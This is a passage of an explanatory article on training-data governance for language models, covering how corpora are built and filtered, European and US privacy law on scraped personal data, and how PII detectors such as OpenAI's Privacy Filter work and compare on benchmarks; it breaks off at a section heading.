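# Training data governance for language models: removing personal data, reducing bias, teaching values and filtering for safety

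## How a training corpus is built and where it can be changed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train the network on a corpus, an enormous collection of text, by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Most of what the trained model can produce about living people, chemistry, or how a helpful assistant behaves comes from text that someone decided to leave in the corpus.

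Training data governance means making those decisions deliberately. Developers use it to try to protect the privacy of people who appear in the text, represent groups of people fairly, teach values they have chosen, and keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In practice, they apply a few operations to documents at a few points in a long process.

### One page's way into a model

Suppose a school's website carries this notice (school and teacher are both invented):

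> Dr Maria Keller runs the chemistry lab at Northfield School; parents can reach her on 555-0142. She warns her pupils never to mix bleach with ammonia. The mixture gives off a toxic gas.

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, 2026) points out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, offers an unusually clear view of what happens next, because its makers published the data and the code along with the models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, began with 252.6 billion web documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. The pool shrank at every step:

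| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 252.6 billion |
| After simple rules and language identification | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

So about one crawled document in eighty reached the model, though a great many of the others were copies.

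The crawler delivers HTML in which the notice sits among menus, buttons and cookie banners, so extraction software has to pull out the readable text. The choice of extractor affects how well the trained model performs. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) gained at least 2.5 points on a set of 22 benchmark tasks just by replacing Common Crawl's ready-made text with the output of a better extractor. In *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, Microsoft AI reports that many off-the-shelf extraction methods drop mathematics and code and keep the prose around them.

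Rules that take little compute come next. Ettinger and colleagues removed pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, or contained stock spam phrases. They then used a small classifier to identify the language of each page and kept only those in English. The Keller notice might be removed at this stage, because it is 33 words long and a common rule deletes anything of 50 words or fewer. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) lowered that limit to 25 for the corpus they built at the Chinese company Meituan, so their rule would have kept the notice.

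Deduplication follows. Exact copies are easy: software computes a fingerprint (a hash) of each text and keeps one document per fingerprint. Near-copies, such as the same notice under a different page header, need a measure of similarity. The usual one is the Jaccard similarity *s*. Cut each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words; *s* is the number of runs that two documents share, divided by the number of distinct runs in both together. Nobody can compare billions of documents pair by pair, so a method called MinHash reduces each document to a short list of hash values, built so that any one value agrees between two documents with probability *s*. The pipeline in *MoganBert-TR* (2026), the report on a Turkish language model, uses 14 groups of eight values. Two documents count as a match if all eight values agree in at least one group, which happens with probability

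1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

That is about 92% for documents with a similarity of 0.8 and about 5% for documents with a similarity of 0.5. A near-copy can therefore be missed by chance, so a corpus may still contain some after a developer says it has removed duplicates.

Finding passages repeated inside otherwise different documents takes a further search. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a drop-down menu listing the months of the year, which appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl. Developers deduplicate mainly because repetition wastes training effort, but doing so also reduces how much text a model memorises word for word.

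Ettinger and colleagues sorted the remaining pages into 480 bins, using 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality within each topic, and then decided how much of each bin to use. They discarded the worst tiers and repeated the best up to seven times, deliberately reintroducing repetition after duplicates had been removed. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters from the web and the rest from academic PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopedias.

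### Pretraining, midtraining and post-training

Pretraining is the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of this whole mix. Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens are modest by 2026 standards. Reflection AI pretrained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), NVIDIA lists more than 20 trillion for one of its open models, and Microsoft AI used 30 trillion.

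Midtraining, which some developers call annealing, continues training on a smaller and more selective mix of data. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and question-answer pairs. By the team's own labels, more than half of it was synthetic, meaning generated by a program, usually another language model. The boundary between pretraining and midtraining is a convention. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts one trillion of the nine trillion tokens behind NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 as midtraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) describes an open model with 3.2 trillion tokens of midtraining after 8 trillion of pretraining. So when two developers both report an intervention "in midtraining", that stage may account for a fiftieth of one model's training tokens and more than a quarter of the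 other's.

Post-training turns the resulting model into an assistant. For Olmo 3, this had three parts: fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at a task. By the same comparison, post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used in pretraining.

These sizes determine where a small collection of text can have any effect. Ten million tokens of carefully written text would make up one token in roughly 590,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, but one in 10,000 of its midtraining mix. Ettinger and colleagues reserve small, valuable sources for midtraining for this reason. Pretraining and midtraining took about 47 of the 56 days they needed for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, and post-training took about 9. A developer who discovers a problem in the pretraining corpus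 afterwards must therefore either repeat the longest part of training or try to fix the trained model.

Training the full model twice to compare two corpora is too expensive, so developers test changes on small models and extrapolate. *DataComp-LM* provides decent evidence for this practice. It ranked ten ways of curating data and found that scores at 7 billion parameters correlated at 0.84 with scores at 400 million and at 0.98 with scores at 3 billion. But Microsoft AI found a counterexample at a much larger scale. A mix heavy in science and mathematics beat a code-heavy mix on science text in small trials and early in the large runs, then fell behind midway through some 20 trillion tokens. The team suspects the cause was two sources with many near-duplicates, which helped at first but then added nothing new. Much of the research on data interventions uses small models, so there seems to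 be good reason to trust the direction of a result more than its size, especially where the intervention repeats a small set of documents many times.

### Six things a developer can do to a document

| Operation | What the developer does | The notice afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Removes the whole document | Nothing remains, and the safety warning is gone too |
| Mask | Replaces a span and keeps the rest | "NAME runs the chemistry lab at Northfield School; parents can reach her on PHONE. She warns her pupils…" |
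| Rewrite | Has a person or a model write a new version | "A chemistry teacher warns that bleach and ammonia together give off a toxic gas." |
| Add | Puts a new document beside it | "A user asked an AI assistant how to make the gas. It declined, and explained how to air the room." |
| Upsample | Repeats the document | The same three sentences, four times instead of once |
| Hide from the loss | Leaves the text in place but does not train the model to predict certain tokens | The full notice, with no training signal from the digits 555-0142 |

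Filtering means dropping documents because of what they contain, and redaction means deleting, masking or replacing a span of text. Pipelines combine these operations. The *MoganBert-TR* pipeline masks personal data in the same pass that drops low-quality pages. Ettinger and colleagues had a language model rewrite mathematical web pages for midtraining, which produced 5.6 billion tokens. Microsoft AI keeps all model-written text out of pretraining. When it uses a language model to clean a page, the model may only keep or delete existing text.

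Hiding tokens from the loss needs a little more explanation. The loss is the number that training pushes down, and for a document of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, … it is

L = − Σ *mₜ* log *p*(*xₜ* | *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁)

Normally every *mₜ* is 1, so training penalizes the model for each token to which it gave a low probability. Setting *mₜ* to 0 for the digits of the phone number removes the penalty for those tokens. The model still receives the digits as context for the words that follow, but it is not trained to produce them.

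### Word lists, classifiers and large models as labellers

Because a corpus can contain billions of documents, software has to pick out the ones to change. The simplest tool is a word list, which is a set of terms, patterns or web addresses, any of which triggers the operation. It takes very little computing power and anyone can inspect it, but it ignores context. A list that includes "toxic gas" would flag both the Keller notice and instructions for producing such a gas.

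A small classifier learns from examples instead. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the standard recipe for quality filtering. Take a small set of good documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, turn each into a list of numbers that represents its content, and fit a simple statistical model that tells the two sets apart. The model then gives every page in the corpus a score between 0 and 1, and the developer keeps the top fraction. For an ideal classifier the score is

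*s*(*x*) = *p*_good(*x*) / (*p*_good(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

where the two *p*'s are the probabilities of finding document *x* in each set. A page can thus score well mostly by being unlike the ordinary web, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering often made models worse at predicting the good set while it improved their test results. "Quality" is whatever separates one pile of examples from another. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, used chat transcripts and answers to questions as their good pile. Such a filter can also push out dialects that the good pile happens to lack.

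The most flexible labeller is a large language model with written instructions. Ettinger and colleagues used two on their academic PDFs, one to find sensitive personal details on the first page and another to identify the type of document, because an employer's name means something different in a conference paper than in a bank statement. Running such a model over a whole web corpus takes too much computation, so developers often use its labels on a sample to train a smaller model. Li and colleagues at Meituan had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 500,000 documents, then trained a 300-million-parameter classifier on those labels and used it on the rest. The small model then inherits the large one's mistakes. *Index SLM Technical Report* describes cleaning most of the corpus with plain rules to avoid introducing bias this way.

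### Precision, recall and the problem of rare targets

Each classifier produces a score, and the developer must choose a threshold above which to act. *OPEN-1B* (2026) kept pages from one collection only if their educational score was at least 3, which retained roughly a quarter of them. Recall and precision measure how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of target documents that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are targets. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

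Thresholds can matter more than the choice of tool. At Meituan, the traditional filtering rules with their usual limits would have kept under 33% of 39.1 billion web documents. The team dropped five rules, loosened three and exempted technical pages, which kept about 87%. One of the old rules deleted any page with less than 80% alphabetic characters, so it could delete pages of equations. The new rules had a precision of 90% on the team's samples. If that holds across the corpus, roughly 490 million of the 4.9 billion deleted documents should have been kept.

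Precision is much lower when targets are rare, even with a good classifier, because the other documents far outnumber them. If 1,000 of a million documents contain something the developer wants to remove, a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 950 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 documents, which is 9,990. Under 9% of the 10,940 documents it removes are therefore targets. Even 50% precision would require a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

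The documents a filter wrongly removes resemble its targets, so losing them matters more than losing a random 1% of the corpus, which hardly anyone would notice. For example, a filter for chemical weapons also removes safety notices and toxicology lectures, and a filter for personal data also removes local history.

Developers therefore chain filters, running one that needs little compute first and a more compute-intensive one second. In the example, the second filter processes only the 10,940 flagged documents, about 1% of the corpus. Suppose it too has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. About 902 targets and 100 non-targets then remain flagged, so precision rises to 90%. Overall recall falls to about 90%, because the second filter loses some targets and can't recover those the first missed. The calculation is optimistic, because documents that the first filter wrongly flagged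 are likely to be hard for the second to classify as well. If the second filter wrongly confirms 10% of them, precision drops to about 47%. Filters for hazardous biology use this two-stage design, and Li and colleagues at Meituan used it to filter for quality, applying rules first and a trained classifier second.

### Why the four aims collide

The Keller notice shows how these aims can conflict. A privacy filter that drops the page, or masks the name and pronouns, removes a phone number that nobody needs, but also one of the corpus's examples of a woman running a chemistry lab. A developer working on representation would want to keep that example, but counting such examples would require recording people's gender, which is itself personal data. A filter for dangerous chemistry might remove the page because of its last two sentences, but a developer who wants to teach a model to care about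 safety would want to keep it, because a teacher's warning is an excellent text for that purpose.

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, argue that developers have to balance performance, fairness, inclusivity and safety, and that their values already shape how they define a quality filter. Masking part of a page instead of dropping the whole page eases some of these conflicts because it keeps most of the text. It does not help when the same fact is both the hazard and the warning, and the developer then has to decide which aim comes first. The people in the text usually do not know about this decision, and Ziems and colleagues note that many of them do not know their writing is in a corpus.

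## What counts as personal data in a training corpus

The phone number in the Keller notice is an easy case because hardly anyone would object to removing it and software can recognize its format. The harder privacy disputes are about text with no recognizable format, and people in these disputes often mean different things by "private".

Engineers usually use "personal data" to mean personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and account numbers. Many of these have a recognisable form, so a program can search for them.

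European law uses a much wider term, "personal data", which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Schrodinger's data* (2026), splits this into two questions: whether the information relates to a person, through its content, purpose or effect, and whether someone could identify that person. Even if a developer masks the name in the notice, "runs the chemistry lab at Northfield School" is still personal data, because anyone can look up who runs the lab.

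The GDPR classes some personal data as special-category data, including data that reveal a person's health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. It prohibits processing these data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity is a theory of privacy, not a legal category. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the view that information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, whether or not it is public. A post about chemotherapy is appropriate on a support forum, but its author may reasonably object to finding it in a training corpus.

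These notions give different answers on the same text:

| Text | PII? | Personal data (GDPR)? | Special-category data? | Out of context in a corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A CV posted online | Name, email, phone | Yes | Sometimes, e.g. work for a church | Probably, since its owner wrote it for employers |
| A court judgment naming a witness | Name | Yes | Depends on the case | Depends on why the court printed the name |
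| A politician's birthday | Date of birth | Yes | No | No |
| A pseudonymous forum user's posts | Often none | Yes, if someone could realistically work out who wrote them | Often, on a health forum | Probably |

Software that removes PII would delete the politician's birthday, which is in every encyclopedia, and keep the forum posts, which might reveal somebody's illness.

A person's posts can together identify them even if no single post does. Suppose a forum user mentions, over several years, living in a town of 40,000 adults, working as a nurse, having twins and growing up in Portugal. If one adult in 50 there is a nurse, one in 60 has twins and one in 100 grew up in Portugal, each fact alone fits at least 400 people. But if the facts are independent, the expected number of adults who fit all three is 40,000 / (50 × 60 × 100), or about 0.13, so the user is probably the only one. Facts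 about people tend to be correlated, which can raise the number, but a few more posts with personal details would lower it again.

Whether such posts are legally personal data can depend on who holds them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national regulators issue joint guidance, takes this view in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft follows a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that pseudonymised data, in which stand-ins replace names, are not automatically personal data for every recipient (Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, 2026). According to Iceland's Data Protection Authority in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), the working test is whether someone can single out a record, link it to other data, or infer something about an individual. A developer with a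 whole web crawl seems badly placed to benefit from the ruling, because the crawl may well include the local newspaper article that names the nurse with twins.

### Early counts in two text corpora

In 2023 researchers had little idea how much personal information the standard corpora contained. Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, drew up a taxonomy from the laws of several countries and then went looking. Their six classes are:

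- characteristics from birth, such as nationality
- statuses that develop during life, such as immunization status
- membership of social groups, such as a team or a university
- strings of characters, such as card numbers and email addresses
- records, such as health files
- details of a situation, such as a time or a GPS location

They also set four levels of risk, based on how few people the information fits and how sensitive it is. The levels range from low, for information that fits a large group, to extreme, for information that both picks out one person and reveals something sensitive. The nurse's posts include information from several low-risk classes, which shows why the classes matter in combination.

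Subramani and colleagues searched only for character strings, the easiest class of personal data to find. They ran Microsoft's detection tool Presidio and a set of hand-written patterns over C4, which has 365 million web documents, and the Pile, which has 211 million documents from mixed sources. Presidio flagged 19.6 million phone numbers and 9.1 million email addresses in C4. The team checked 200 random detections of each type by hand and scored how closely each flagged span matched real personal information. Phone numbers averaged 94% and email addresses 99%, so nearly all of those were real. Credit card numbers averaged 13%, so most of the 61,000 that Presidio flagged were probably false alarms.

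They also read the 100 C4 documents with the most detections, which included 31 dumps of mobile numbers with the owners' names, eight US voter lists with addresses, and five logs of bank transactions. A developer can remove documents like these by blocking a few websites. However, about 98% of the documents with any detected personal information had six instances or fewer, and a blocklist can't clear those up.

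The study is now dated, since C4 comes from a 2019 crawl and Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 34 times its size. The counts also leave out the other five classes.

### The CommonPool audit

The most thorough recent audit examined CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image addresses with captions. Its curators drew the list from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022 and released it in 2023 for research. To protect privacy, the download script blurs every face that a detection program has marked, unless the user turns the feature off.

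In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million image-caption pairs, a thousandth of the full dataset. They used text-recognition software to extract any writing in the images, then ran Presidio and keyword searches over that writing and the captions. Presidio often mistook random digits for identity or account numbers, so the team inspected what it flagged and counted only what they could confirm. They then multiplied the counts by roughly a thousand to estimate totals for the full dataset, with confidence intervals for the sampling error.

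They found credit cards, driver's licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. They estimate that the full dataset includes at least 136,000 images of CVs belonging to people with a public online presence, and at least 100 million images of human faces that the blurring tool missed. The curators had measured the face detector's recall at about 91%, but in a dataset this large, missing 9% of faces still leaves a great many unblurred.

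The team also confirmed 142 samples that linked a full name to a sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. One caption named a high school student at a queer event. The student had given the picture to a news site for an article, which is hard to interpret as agreeing to appear in a training set.

The audit suggests that a curator's good-faith privacy measures can miss a great deal in a text corpus too. Text developers also draw on Common Crawl, so their raw material includes the pages around these images. The audit's numbers, however, do not apply to text corpora. A text pipeline discards pictures, so a photographed passport normally never reaches a language model, although a scanned one might if the developer runs text recognition on PDFs. But a text pipeline keeps the body of the page, which CommonPool lacks, including the whole article about the student and every CV that somebody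 typed into a web page. Text developers also apply different filters. The figure of 136,000 could therefore be far too low or far too high as an estimate of the CVs in a text corpus.

### European law: legitimate interest and erasure

The GDPR covers personal data even when anyone can read them online, so a developer who scrapes them needs one of six legal grounds. Consent is rarely practical, because the developer has no relationship with the people in the text. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) state that publishing something online does not amount to consent. The absence of a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers should not access, does not amount to consent either.

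Developers usually rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis for using personal data, which has three conditions. The developer must pursue a lawful and clearly stated interest. The developer must need the personal data for that interest, because no less intrusive alternative would be equally effective. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest.

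That last condition, the balancing test, depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. In the EDPB's examples, users can expect scraping on an open platform that warns them about it, but not on one that forbids it. A developer of a text model would generally pass the test by using only freely accessible material that the people concerned had clearly made public themselves, provided the developer also respected copyright objections, limited memorisation, named its sources and helped people exercise their rights. Few web corpora meet these conditions. The Keller notice doesn't count as material people made public themselves, because the school published it.

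No filter catches all special-category data. To address this, the EDPB draws on a 2019 judgment on search engines, in which the Court of Justice applied the prohibition on processing such data only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer might rely on this for data it collects by accident, if it filters before collecting, deletes what it later finds and prevents the model from revealing any that remain. The EDPB's guidance is still a draft, and was open for comment until 30 October 2026.

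The EDPB's earlier Opinion 28/2024, of December 2024, addresses whether a trained model itself contains personal data. *AI development meets GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that models are "not always anonymous" and that regulators must judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from them. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a truly anonymous model may remain lawful to operate even if its developer processed the training data unlawfully. Regulators can still fine the developer or order it to erase those data.

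People in the EU can ask a company to erase their data and can object to the company processing it. Finding the right records in a training corpus is difficult. A developer that does not need to identify the people in its data does not have to comply with an erasure request unless the person supplies enough information to identify themselves, so people may have to hand over more personal data to get some removed. The EDPB concedes that "personal data cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model. It recommends filtering the model's outputs for now and considering unlearning techniques, which remove specific data from a model, as they improve. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB's candour about this but complains that its requirements do not always reflect the difficulty. In practice, an erasure request seems likely to affect the next model but not the current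 one.

Opting out before collection avoids this, and the EDPB suggests that developers keep lists of people who object. But these lists help only people who know to sign up. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, and asked for them to be removed. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

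### A pending change to the GDPR

These rules may change in 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would have narrowed the definition of personal data and stated in the GDPR that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that the member states had come to oppose the AI provision. But on 21 October the Council, which represents their governments, agreed a negotiating position that includes it as Article 88bis. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) notes that the Council's position keeps the existing definition of personal data.

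KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes proposed rules under which developers could rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when building and running AI. People could object regardless of the legal ground the developer used. Special-category data could remain in training data only if left there by accident. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A separate new article would treat pseudonymised data as non-personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people they describe.

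The main disagreement is over the balancing test. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that the new article would presume that a company's interest prevails, which its founder Max Schrems calls "digital expropriation". If noyb is right, developers would no longer need to consider what the people in their corpus could expect. According to KIberblick, the balancing test still applies because the article refers to the existing ground of legitimate interest. In that case, the article mostly confirms what developers already do.

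None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the institutions have to negotiate. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text.

### Is public text fair to use?

Some American states largely exempt public text from their privacy laws. California and Oregon both exclude "publicly available" information from their definitions of personal data, as Hong and colleagues explained in 2025. In California this originally meant government records, but an amendment extended it to anything that a business reasonably believes a person lawfully made public, or that appeared in widely distributed media. Oregon's exemption is similar. Both laws apply only above certain thresholds, such as handling the data of 100,000 residents, and only Oregon's covers non-profits.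 A CV on an open website is thus personal data in the EU but possibly not in California. California's exemption does not cover material shared with a restricted audience, or uses inconsistent with the purpose of publication, and it seems unclear how far that last limit would apply to model training.

The exemption rests on an argument that many scrapers also make. People who publish on the open web know that strangers will read, copy and quote them. Search engines already index their pages, and few people want that to stop. Training on text that was already public discloses nothing new, and requiring consent would amount to a ban because nobody can ask billions of people for permission. The EDPB accepts part of this argument. It says that, as a rule of thumb, people who put their own data in full public view are more likely to expect others to process that data.

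Text that anyone can read is not necessarily fair to use. The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog calls the belief that public data are harmless the "public information fallacy". Information scattered across old and obscure pages is hard to find and assemble, which protects it in practice, and a scraper removes that protection by gathering it in one place. The person described in a text is also often not the person who published it. Training differs from search indexing, too, because a search engine operator can stop listing a page on request, while a developer cannot easily remove that page from a trained model.

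The argument from publicity looks sound for the politician's birthday and fairly good for an essay on someone's own blog. It is shaky for the CV and fails for Dr Keller, who didn't publish her number. But contextual integrity is hard to put into practice, because the norms of a setting are mostly not written on the page. Developers can't turn the theory into a rule that a filter could apply to billions of documents.

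### Borrowing the courts' rules on names

Courts have long had to make rules about what personal information to withhold, because they publish their decisions while protecting some of the people in them. Peter Henderson, Mark Krass and colleagues at Stanford proposed using those rules to filter training data. Stanford HAI's *Borrowing from the Law to Filter Training Data for Foundation Models* (2022) describes how they assembled Pile of Law, a large collection of court opinions, administrative decisions, statutes and casebooks, and catalogued how courts handle private information.

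No US jurisdiction reveals minors' names, social security numbers, financial account numbers or dates of birth. Whether courts disclose other information depends on the case. They normally name the parties to a civil suit and disclose criminal records, but they often give pseudonyms to victims of sexual assault and to asylum seekers who report torture. Published decisions therefore record thousands of judgments about when to withhold a name, and a model can learn from them. Henderson's team trained a model to predict whether a paragraph in an immigration case should use a pseudonym, and it was right 80% of the time. Sentences about asylum and torture made it more likely to choose a pseudonym than sentences about criminal offences did, which matches the law.

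An accuracy of 80% is hard to judge without knowing what share of the paragraphs use pseudonyms. If 75% of them did, a program that always chose a pseudonym would be right 75% of the time. An error rate of 20% is also high when a mistake might expose someone who fled torture.

The proposal works best for the witness in the judgment, because the developer can adopt the decision of a court that knew the facts. It works less well for the other examples. The fixed rule on dates of birth makes sense for litigants but would delete the politician's birthday. No judge has ruled on the CV or the forum posts, so a model would have to extrapolate from immigration cases to the rest of the web, and from American norms to those of other countries. Henderson's team named the first of these extrapolations as their next question, asking whether a model could learn to pseudonymise asylum seekers across the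 whole internet.

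## How personal data are found and redacted

To remove the phone number from the Keller notice, a developer needs a detector that marks the span "555-0142" and a rule for handling marked spans. Even a perfect detector of personally identifiable information (PII) would leave most of the nurse's forum posts unchanged.

### Patterns and named-entity recognition

The simplest detector is a regular expression, a pattern that matches strings of a given form. *SantaCoder* (2023), the report on an early code-writing model, lists the ones its team used. The email pattern matches a run of characters without spaces, followed by an @ sign, a domain, a dot and a short ending. The pattern for an IP address, the number that identifies a device on the internet, matches any four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by dots, so it also matches software versions such as 2.14.0.3.

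Patterns for payment cards can include a checksum test, because a fixed formula determines the last digit of a card number from the others. The test rejects most random strings of digits, but one in ten passes by chance, and the web contains many serial numbers and product codes. This may be why most of the card numbers that Presidio flagged in C4 looked like false alarms.

Names have no fixed format, so finding them takes a trained model. In named-entity recognition, developers train a model on sentences in which people have labelled the persons, places and organisations, and the model then labels them in new text. Presidio combines this method with pattern matching. It can label "Maria Keller" as a person, but it does not distinguish a private individual, such as a chemistry teacher, from a public figure, such as a head of state.

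A model trained specifically on PII can outperform patterns, even on the types of data the patterns cover. For *StarCoder* (2023), a later code model, the team fine-tuned a small network on code with hand-marked names, usernames, emails, passwords, keys and IP addresses. The network's F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), was above 90% for names, emails and IP addresses and 73% for passwords. It outperformed the patterns on emails, IP addresses and keys, the three types they covered.

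### How Privacy Filter labels text

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free detector of personally identifiable information (PII) that developers can run on their own machines. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains how it was built.

The developers first pretrained a small language model to predict the next token. They then replaced its output layer, which scored every token in the vocabulary, with one that scores 33 labels. A model that predicts the next token can use only the text before it, but the words after a number often show what the number is, so the developers also let the model use the 128 tokens on either side of each token. Finally, they trained the model on labelled text, some public and some synthetic. They used a model from the GPT-5 family to label public text that lacked labels.

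The labels cover eight categories: private people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, inside or end of a span, or as a span of its own. One more label marks tokens outside any span, for a total of 33 labels (8 × 4 + 1).

Choosing the likeliest label for each token separately can give an impossible result. Suppose the model scores two tokens of the Keller notice like this:

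| Token | Begin | End | Single | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 60% | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Keller | 0% | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The likeliest labels are "begin" and then "outside", a name that starts and never ends. Privacy Filter instead uses constrained Viterbi decoding, which searches for the best legal sequence of labels *y*₁, …, *y*_T as a whole. It maximises

Σ [ *sₜ*(*yₜ*) + *a*(*yₜ*₋₁, *yₜ*) ]

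where *sₜ* is the model's score for a label at token *t* (here, the logarithm of the percentage) and *a* is a score for moving from one label to the next. Forbidden moves score minus infinity. If all legal moves score the same, "begin, end" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and "single, outside" has 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the decoder marks the whole name. Developers can adjust the scores for moves. Making it easier to enter a span and stay in it raises recall and usually lowers precision.

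Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one token, because each layer contains 128 small subnetworks and sends each token through four of them. This makes it small enough to run on a laptop. It accepts 128,000 tokens at once, but if all eight of its layers use the same 128-token window, text more than 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens away cannot affect a token's label. de Bourcy and colleagues tested conversations that define "marigold" as a code word for an account number and give the number much later. Recall fell as the distance between the definition and the number grew. They suspect that the training data had too few such cases, but the window alone would be enough to explain the drop over long distances.

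### Privacy Filter and its rivals on benchmarks

OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter has an F1 of 96% on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages. On a corrected version, the F1 is 97.43%, with a precision of 96.79% and a recall of 98.08%. To make the correction, the team reviewed spans that the filter had flagged but the benchmark had not labelled. A larger model judged that about 10,000 of these were PII, human reviewers agreed with it on all 100 they checked, and the team stopped counting them as errors. The review did not cover PII that both the benchmark and the filter had missed, so true recall may be slightly lower. These figures are calculated over tokens. For whole spans, de Bourcy and colleagues report 92.6% before the correction and 94.2% after it.

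Privacy Filter scored much lower in other people's tests. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) presents a smaller model that takes its list of categories as an input, so a developer can change what it looks for without retraining it. In the paper's test on SPY, a set of legal questions and medical consultations, this model scored 47.1% and Privacy Filter scored 37.3%. But SPY labels only the details of the person asking the question, so a detector that also masks a doctor's name loses precision. When de Bourcy and colleagues fine-tuned Privacy Filter on a tenth of SPY's training data, its token-level F1 rose from 54.5% to 96.2%. Most of the low score therefore seems to reflect SPY's labelling rules, which the filter could learn quickly.

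Three more comparisons appear in *Meddies-PII* (2026), which describes a detector for clinical text; *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026); and *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), an outside evaluation on 32 benchmarks.

| Test | Privacy Filter (F1) | Comparison (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SPY, run by Zaratiana and colleagues | 37.3% | 47.1% (their GLiNER2-PII) |
| SPY medical, run by Uppala | 46.4% | 70.2% (GPT-4o) |
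| AI4Privacy, run by Uppala | 85.5% | 57.7% (an older GLiNER) |
| Meddies-PII Benchmark | 54.0% | 87.8% (the Meddies model) |
| Human-labelled text in seven languages, run by Graehl | 37.0% (best variant) | 88.2% (Graehl's tagger) |

The rows can't be compared with one another because the tests count matches differently. Each developer's tool also tends to score highest on that developer's own test. One reason is that a tool can learn the habits of the people who labelled its training data. Adding human-labelled corpora to the training data for Graehl's tagger raised its score on the human-labelled test by ten points but made almost no difference on other text, so its lead comes partly from learning those annotators' habits. Still, the tagger looks like a good fit for corpus work, since much of its training text came from web pages in 35 languages. Open-weight language models that fit on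 a single GPU were less accurate and 30 to 1,100 times slower.

*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best check on these methods, using 200 hand-labelled documents, most of them based on real ones. Some labels mark spans that a redactor must always remove, and others mark spans where the answer depends on context. A redactor's score rises when it covers the mandatory spans and falls when it makes stray or sloppy redactions. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 and the best large models averaged 0.71. When 85 people redacted documents from the set, they agreed with the labels on 89.4% of the mandatory spans but only 47.7% of the context-dependent ones. No detector can score near 100% on the context-dependent spans, because people do not agree on the right answer.

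### What detectors miss

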